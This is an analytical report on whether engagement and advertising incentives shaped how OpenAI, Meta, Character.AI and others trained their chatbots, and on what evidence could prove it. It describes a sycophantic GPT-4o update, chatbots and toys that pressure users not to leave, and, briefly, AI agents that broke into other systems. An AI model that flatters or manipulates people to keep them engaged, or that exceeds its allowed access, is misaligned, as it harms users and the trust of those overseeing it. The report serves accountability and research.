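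Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's income. Its total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal report. Ads therefore made up about 4% of the total using the steadier rate of ad revenue, or 6% using the Cyber Monday figure, up from about 2.5% in August.

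OpenAI missed its target of a billion weekly users for 2025 but had passed that number by August 2026. In December it reported 1.2 billion, of whom 100 million, or about one in twelve, pay for a subscription, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report.

As a rough estimate, advertising revenue of $2 billion a year is less than $2 for each of the 1.1 billion people who don't pay. If ads reach only four in ten of them, it is about $4.50 for each person who sees ads. Someone who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year. For now, OpenAI earns far more by persuading a free user to subscribe than by showing them a few more ads.

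The comparison could change if advertising grows as OpenAI expects. In April the company told investors that ads would bring in $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by the end of the decade, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026). Spread across 1.2 billion users, $100 billion would be about $83 per user a year, close to the price of a one-year Go subscription.

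OpenAI could raise much of that money without making anyone use ChatGPT more. It could bring ads to more countries, and by late October it had extended them to 89, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. (The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83, but the 63 countries it reports for September plus the 26 new ones make 89.) OpenAI could also show ads to more of its existing users. Digiday cites an estimate that ads reach only 43.4% of eligible users in the United States and 27.8% in Mexico.

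At some point, though, growth would have to come from each person using the chatbot more. New Street Research, an analysis firm that Digiday cites, expects the number of commercial chats to rise from 45.9 billion in 2026 to nearly 380 billion in 2030, with the share of chats that carry ads rising from 20% to 28%. If the commercial chats are the ones with ads, the total number of chats would have to grow almost sixfold. New users alone couldn't supply that growth, since six times ChatGPT's current users would be most of humanity. Even if the number of users doubled, each person would have to hold about three times as many chats. This is an outside forecast, not OpenAI's plan, but it shows how much an optimistic advertising forecast can depend on heavier use.

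### Paying for clicks and sponsored agents

The way advertisers pay also affects what kind of use is valuable. OpenAI said in August that in most campaigns, advertisers now pay for a click or another result, such as a purchase, instead of paying each time someone sees an ad. If one viewer in 200 clicks and a click costs $4, OpenAI earns an average of two cents each time an ad appears. But the value varies widely between conversations. Someone comparing vacuum cleaners for ten minutes may well click on an ad, while someone who talks about depression all evening sees no ads and costs OpenAI money to serve.

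Under current rules, advertising gives OpenAI more reason to encourage shopping than companionship. A model could encourage shopping by ending an answer about sore feet with an offer to help choose running shoes. Nobody has reported that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to do this. A researcher looking for the influence of ads should still count such offers as well as measure the length of conversations.

Long personal chats could still have indirect value for OpenAI. They strengthen the habit of opening ChatGPT, and OpenAI can use past chats to choose later ads. Its rule keeps ads away from sensitive conversations, but the same person may see ads in a later chat about something else, such as holidays.

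New formats may make it harder to apply the promise to keep ads separate from answers. OpenAI has said it will explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT, and CNA reports that the company began testing agents sponsored by businesses in September. If a shop's agent answers questions in the chat, the conversation is the advertisement. OpenAI could label it clearly and leave its ordinary answers untouched, but the sponsor would have an incentive to keep the conversation going until the person buys.

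### Revenue replaces weekly users

On 3 December 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that the company's main metric would change from weekly users to "time-discounted revenue" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*). This means expected future revenue, with later revenue counting for less. OpenAI hopes to go public in 2027 and expects to spend $45 billion more this year than it takes in.

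Brockman described weekly users as a "proxy" that takes a second step to turn into revenue. In his memo, quoted in Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*, he wrote that if the same spending would bring more users in one region but more expected revenue in another, OpenAI should favour the region with more expected revenue, all else equal. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the company still plans to increase its weekly users.

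The new metric could weaken the pressure to increase engagement, because extra visits from free users count only if they lead to ad revenue or subscriptions. But Brockman also asked staff to plan most projects over about six months, since two years is "an eternity in AI". A flattering model may raise subscriptions in that time and lose people's trust only later.

His memo is also hard to square with the January promise to put trust above revenue. The two can be compatible if OpenAI treats trust as a firm limit on how it pursues revenue. Brockman did tell staff to resist pressures that get in the way of the mission, and said OpenAI would continue to prioritize safeguards. But outsiders can't see how managers apply these instructions when a profitable change makes the chatbot slightly less trustworthy.

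### Has advertising changed a chatbot?

The claim that advertising leads to engagement-driven models has a sound economic basis, but the history of chatbots so far doesn't support its strongest form. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update more than nine months before it showed its first ad, and Turley announced the goal of 5% more daily users four months before that ad, so advertising revenue can't have been the immediate reason for either. A company that expects to sell ads later has some reason to build users' habits early, and OpenAI had advertising plans by December 2025, when Altman delayed them in his "code red" memo. No published account says those plans influenced which model it released.

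Companion apps show similar pressure without depending on ads. A ban on chatbot advertising would not have stopped Replika from charging for erotic role-play, offering daily rewards or sending manipulative replies when users said goodbye.

Meta's case comes closest to supporting the claim, because the company depends on ads and tested unprompted chatbot messages partly to improve retention. But an app funded by subscriptions could use the same feature to prevent cancellations.

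OpenAI cut back the teasers in GPT-5.3 Instant a month after its ads began. This is only weak evidence that advertising had no influence, because the company had barely started selling ads.

So far, there is no public evidence that an advertising target has changed how any company trained a chatbot. Researchers outside the companies could look for signs of such a change. Because OpenAI has introduced ads country by country and only on its cheaper plans, researchers could send ChatGPT the same questions from accounts with and without ads, before and after each launch, and count how often it suggests a purchase or invites another message.

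A difference between the accounts would be a reason to investigate further, though it may only reflect different models or instructions for each plan. Finding no difference would prove less, because if OpenAI used advertising results to train or choose a model that it then gave to everyone, subscribers who see no ads would get the same altered answers.

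## What leaks, lawsuits and press accounts can prove about training

Comparing ChatGPT's answers with and without ads could reveal a change in its behaviour, but not what OpenAI had rewarded in training. Most leaks, lawsuits and press accounts have the same limitation. People who cite them often conclude that a company "optimized for engagement", which can mean any of four things:

1. The company tracked an engagement metric.
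2. Managers set the metric as a target.
3. The metric decided which model the company released.
4. The company used the metric as a reward in training.

These claims form a kind of ladder. Each is usually harder to prove than the one before, and proving one doesn't prove the next.

Companies track many numbers that they aren't trying to raise. OpenAI has to know how many people use ChatGPT each hour just to keep enough computers running. Character.AI reports children's time on its app to their parents, so it would need to measure that time even if it wanted the figure to fall.

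Managers can also hit a target without changing a model. OpenAI could have pursued its goal of 5% more daily users through marketing or a better image generator. Mint reports that in the December 2026 memo making revenue OpenAI's main metric, Brockman told staff the company would sometimes build new capabilities for paying customers first. That affects who gets a feature and when, but it needn't change how ChatGPT talks.

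We can't show that a metric decided a release without knowing what managers would have done if the numbers had been different. Nobody outside OpenAI knows that about HH, the sycophantic GPT-4o candidate, which did well on both user preference and return rates. And a metric used only to choose between finished models played no part in training the chosen one.

Even proof that a company rewarded a metric wouldn't show how the reward changed the chatbot. Meta's researchers rewarded answers likely to get a heart, partly because hearts correlated with retention, and the resulting chatbot kept saying goodbye. They could trace this to the reward only because they had also trained an otherwise identical chatbot without it.

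A later claim can also be true when an earlier one is false. For example, an engineer could add a reward for longer conversations even if no executive had made them a target.

### Postmortems and unnamed employees

A company's postmortem is a first-hand account, but the company decides what goes into it. The most believable parts are those that make the company look bad. OpenAI had little reason to invent the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or its testers' doubts, so its admissions about both are about the strongest public evidence available.

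A postmortem's omissions are much weaker evidence. OpenAI omitted the A/B tests and the testers' doubts from its first explanation of the April 2025 update, and neither postmortem mentions the training on head-to-head choices that The Wall Street Journal later reported. So the absence of return rates from OpenAI's account of its training is only slight evidence that the company never rewarded them.

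What unnamed employees could see matters more than how many of them there are. Someone on the product team can know that HH had a better return rate without knowing which scores went into its training. The two people who heard Musk champion "user active seconds" at xAI may be right about the meetings but know nothing about how engineers scored Grok's answers. The Journal's sources on head-to-head choices had worked on training, so they are better witnesses to what training rewarded than anyone who only saw a dashboard.

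Several witnesses may also be relying on the same source. If four employees read one Slack post about a test, their agreement shows that the post existed and that they remember it alike, but it doesn't provide four independent confirmations of the test result. People who lost an internal argument may be more eager to talk than people who won it. By the time reporters call, witnesses know how events turned out, which can change what they remember. A tester who found a model "slightly off" in April may sincerely recall, in November, having given a clear warning.

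### Complaints and settlements

In her early ruling in Garcia's case against Character.AI, Judge Conway assumed the alleged facts were true, so news that such a suit can proceed doesn't mean anyone has proved them.

Complaints also tend to combine claims about behaviour with claims about intention. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 allege that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging in ways that encourage users to trust it, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Anyone can test whether ChatGPT is agreeable by talking to it, but it takes evidence from inside the company to show that OpenAI designed it that way to win trust and not because agreeable answers got better ratings.

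A complaint is more useful as evidence when it reproduces a document, because readers can then judge the document without relying on the lawyers' interpretation. The Raine complaint, for example, reproduces OpenAI's published rules on self-harm.

Settlements usually end the search for such evidence without any findings. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that Garcia's case was settled and then dismissed in October 2026. The size of a settlement doesn't help much in judging what a company's documents contain. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta had by then agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. A company may pay that much because its documents are damning, or because it fears that a jury will sympathize with the plaintiffs even without damning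 documents.

### Excerpts and missing messages

Internal messages are often the best evidence a lawsuit produces, but the public usually sees only the ones that suit one side. On 17 September 2026, The New York Times and other publishers filed a brief in their copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft. *OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an 'Existential Threat'* (Katz, 2026) reports that the brief quotes Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as writing that publishers faced an "existential threat" from products that were already "largely substitutive". Search Engine Journal reports that the brief also quotes an OpenAI engineer writing in February 2023 that "no matter how prominently we show the links, users won't click".

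The engineer's message can be read as evidence of an engagement motive, since a person who doesn't click a link stays in ChatGPT, but it reads at least as naturally as a complaint that the links weren't working. The surrounding messages might show which reading is right, though the publishers' lawyers had no duty to quote them.

The same brief cites Microsoft data on how often people clicked links to the publishers' sites. The rate for The Times was 87% to 93% lower in Bing Chat than in Bing's ordinary search. Search Engine Journal points out that the passage doesn't give the date of the data, the number of searches or how they were selected. The court hadn't ruled on the argument when the article appeared.

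Lawyers' selection of documents also limits what the absence of a message can show. The publishers want to prove that ChatGPT replaces newspapers, so their lawyers would have little use for a message about return rates even if they had found one. Its absence from a copyright brief is almost no evidence that no such message exists. New Mexico's lawyers had a better reason to look for messages about engagement at Meta, so the lack of any in the excerpts Reuters quoted is somewhat stronger evidence that none exist.

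Some messages may no longer exist. xAI and X sued OpenAI and Apple in August 2025, accusing them of stifling competition. OpenAI told the court that xAI had told employees to use tools that automatically delete messages, even though xAI was planning to sue and had a legal duty to preserve its records. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accuses Musk's xAI of systematic evidence destruction in antitrust case*, OpenAI said it had received no emails or text messages from the plaintiffs, and no nonpublic documents about the substance of the case. OpenAI asked the court to appoint a neutral forensic inspector.

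This accusation comes from a company that xAI is suing, and it may be exaggerated. If it is accurate, investigators could search xAI's files for a link between "user active seconds" and Grok's training and find nothing, even if someone had written about one.

The attorneys general who oppose Character.AI's bankruptcy sale say bidders received information about the company's safety failures that the judge has not seen, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*.

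### What a chatbot's behaviour can show

Anyone can test a chatbot without the company's permission. Denver7's *Are AI toys safe for kids?* reports that the US Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organization, tested AI-powered toys and found that some tried to keep a child playing when the child wanted to leave. Safe on Social's press-wire commentary *What ChatGPT for Teens Should Teach Us This Digital Citizenship Week* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media's testers found ChatGPT's friendliness towards teenagers "pervasive even in crisis situations".

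Such tests are good evidence of what a product does, which may be enough for a parent, but poor evidence of why it does it. A toy maker that builds on another company's model may never have trained anything, and may only have written "be a loving friend" in the system prompt.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how little sycophancy by itself reveals about a reward. Suppose a company trained its model either with a reward for retention ($R$) or on preference feedback alone ($F$), and an outsider considers the two equally likely. Suppose also that the model would turn out sycophantic ($S$) with probability 0.9 under the retention reward and 0.8 under preference feedback alone. These numbers are invented, but the second should be high, because experiments have shown that people's approval can reward flattery. If the model is sycophantic, then

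$$P(R\mid S)=\frac{P(S\mid R)\,P(R)}{P(S\mid R)\,P(R)+P(S\mid F)\,P(F)}=\frac{0.9\times 0.5}{0.9\times 0.5+0.8\times 0.5}\approx 0.53$$

The outsider's probability rises from 50% to about 53%. Someone who started at 10%, perhaps because return rates are hard to train on, would end at about 11%.

Once it is clear that a model flatters people, further examples add almost no evidence about how it came to do so. If ten users post screenshots and an outsider treats each one as independent evidence, the probability rises to 76%, but that calculation is wrong because all ten users were talking to the same model.

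Evidence favors one explanation of a chatbot's training over another to the extent that it is more likely under the first. Suppose a chatbot would resist goodbyes with probability 0.6 if trained with a retention reward and 0.2 if trained on preference feedback. If the two explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, seeing it plead with users to stay would raise the probability of a retention reward to 75%. Such figures deserve little weight, though, because Chai published a reward for long conversations, yet its chatbots resisted goodbyes less than its commercial competitors' did.

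A leaked settings file would be far stronger evidence. Even if a company that rewarded retention had only a 20% chance of leaking such a file, and a convincing forgery had a 0.2% chance of appearing for a company that didn't, the file would raise the probability that the company rewarded retention from 50% to 99%.

### What the Federal Trade Commission asked

Companies seldom leak such files, but a government can demand them. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. Neither Chai nor Replika's maker, Luka, was among them. The FTC (2025) used a power that lets it conduct wide-ranging studies without a specific law enforcement purpose.

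The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) covers nearly the whole ladder of claims.

| Claim | What the FTC demanded |
|---|---|
| The company tracked engagement | Monthly counts of users, chat sessions and minutes, by age group |
| Managers set engagement as a target | Plans to make people chat more often or for longer, including presentations to investors |
| Engagement decided a release | The standards, metrics and thresholds for deploying each version, and the job title of whoever approved it |
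| The company rewarded engagement in training | An account of how it trained, fine-tuned and tested each product |

The companies also had to describe any link they had drawn between engagement and revenue, and to hand over research on what makes people chat more. The FTC defines research to include A/B tests and documents to include Slack messages. An official of each company had to swear to the answers, which makes them more reliable than a blog post.

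The FTC asked for the median, the 75th percentile and the 95th percentile of time spent, which can reveal heavy use that an average doesn't show. According to Safe on Social, OpenAI has answered criticism of ChatGPT for Teens by saying that the average teenager spends less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. If 6% of teenagers spent three hours a day and the rest spent four minutes, the average would be under 15 minutes, but the median would be four minutes and the 95th percentile would be three hours.

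The order doesn't name reward signals or their weights, so a company could perhaps satisfy the question about training with a general description of learning from human feedback. The questions about deployment mostly concern harm, so a company might give its safety thresholds and leave out the usage results that managers also looked at. The list of monthly figures doesn't include a return rate. The FTC could estimate one by dividing daily users by monthly users, but that wouldn't show whether a particular model had brought people back.

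The public may learn less than the FTC does, because under the order the agency reports confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymously. Readers of a final report might learn that some of the seven companies had tested changes for their effect on session length, but not which companies.

As of December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published any findings from the study. Its earlier study of partnerships between AI developers and large cloud computing companies ended in a staff report in January 2025 (FTC, 2025). The most likely result here is a similar report on companions.

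The FTC's autumn 2026 investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic is separate. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the FTC had demanded documents from both companies about recent safety incidents, most of which involved AI agents that broke into other organizations' systems or otherwise got out of control. According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), the demands also cover marketing materials, and on 26 October the agency required testimony from Anthropic executives. By early November, the FTC had announced no legal action against either company.

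This investigation could still bear on engagement. The FTC is examining whether the companies broke laws against unfair and deceptive practices, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. OpenAI has publicly promised that it doesn't optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. Investigators with access to its records could check that promise against what its engineers did, though nobody has reported that they are doing so.

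### State laws and share offerings

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, lets people sue without waiting for a regulator, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*. As enacted in 2025, the law also requires companies to report annually to the state, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. Those reports will help show how often people in danger talk to chatbots, but not how companies trained their models.

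The right to sue may produce more information, because plaintiffs whose cases go forward can demand documents. But they can demand only what is relevant to their claims. If someone sues because a chatbot had no procedure for responding to suicidal users, a judge may see no reason to make the company hand over its reward weights.

Mills also lists laws in New York and Connecticut. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety by August 2026. She warns that they could leave companies with a patchwork of rules, and recommends transparency, targeted safeguards and more control for parents. Transparency rules would help answer the question of training if they required companies to list the metrics used to choose each model, but not if they only required a label reminding people that they are talking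 to software.

The federal government may limit what states can require. President Trump has directed the FTC to address the legality of state AI laws, according to SAN's *FTC takes aim at AI bias*. The article also says the FTC proposes to treat hidden ideological steering of a chatbot as potentially deceptive, because customers expect truthful and accurate answers. The same argument could apply to a chatbot that a company had secretly trained to keep people talking, although the proposal doesn't concern engagement. The British government plans to strengthen its regulation of chatbots under the Online Safety Act, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*.

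Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose information too. Anthropic's October 2026 filing called individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", meaning that people who like Claude push their employers to buy it, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. That gives Anthropic a commercial reason to please individual users, but it is not evidence that Claude was rewarded for doing so in training. OpenAI filed its own prospectus confidentially in June 2026, Mint reports. A public version might explain which usage numbers its managers follow, and OpenAI could face legal penalties for misleading investors about them. But investors rarely need to know how a company scored a model's answers, so the prospectus probably wouldn't settle whether those numbers were used in training.

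### The records that would answer the question

For the April 2025 update, a handful of records would settle most of what remains in dispute:

- the settings for HH's training run, listing every reward signal and its weight;
- the labels OpenAI used to train each reward model, because a score called "user preference" could in fact predict whether people come back;
- the A/B test results for all the candidates, including the ones OpenAI rejected;
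- the launch record, with the testers' objections, the reasons for the decision and the name of whoever approved it;
- any training runs that left out one reward at a time, which would show what each reward did to the model.

Georgetown Law has asked for some of the same material, along with internal messages about what OpenAI knew of the risk before the launch. Stephanie Nguyen, a former chief technologist of the FTC, helped write its brief. The question could be answered for the other companies with the same kinds of records. If a company's training settings showed no reward for returning users or time spent, and the labels behind each reward model confirmed this, the records would clear the company of the strongest accusation more convincingly than any denial.

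Character.AI's records may be the most at risk. Jones, citing the states' filings, reports that the company told its proposed buyer it had kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. These records might show what the "usage data" in its reported closed loop contained, but not necessarily what the company rewarded.

On 20 November the attorneys general asked the bankruptcy judge to exclude some sensitive data from the sale, along with the models trained on it. They cited earlier cases in which the FTC had ordered companies to destroy models built from improperly obtained data. Destroying Character.AI's models would protect the people whose chats went into them, but it would prevent anyone from testing those models again. A court could keep testing possible by having an independent custodian hold the training records and a sealed copy of each model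 until the remaining cases are over.
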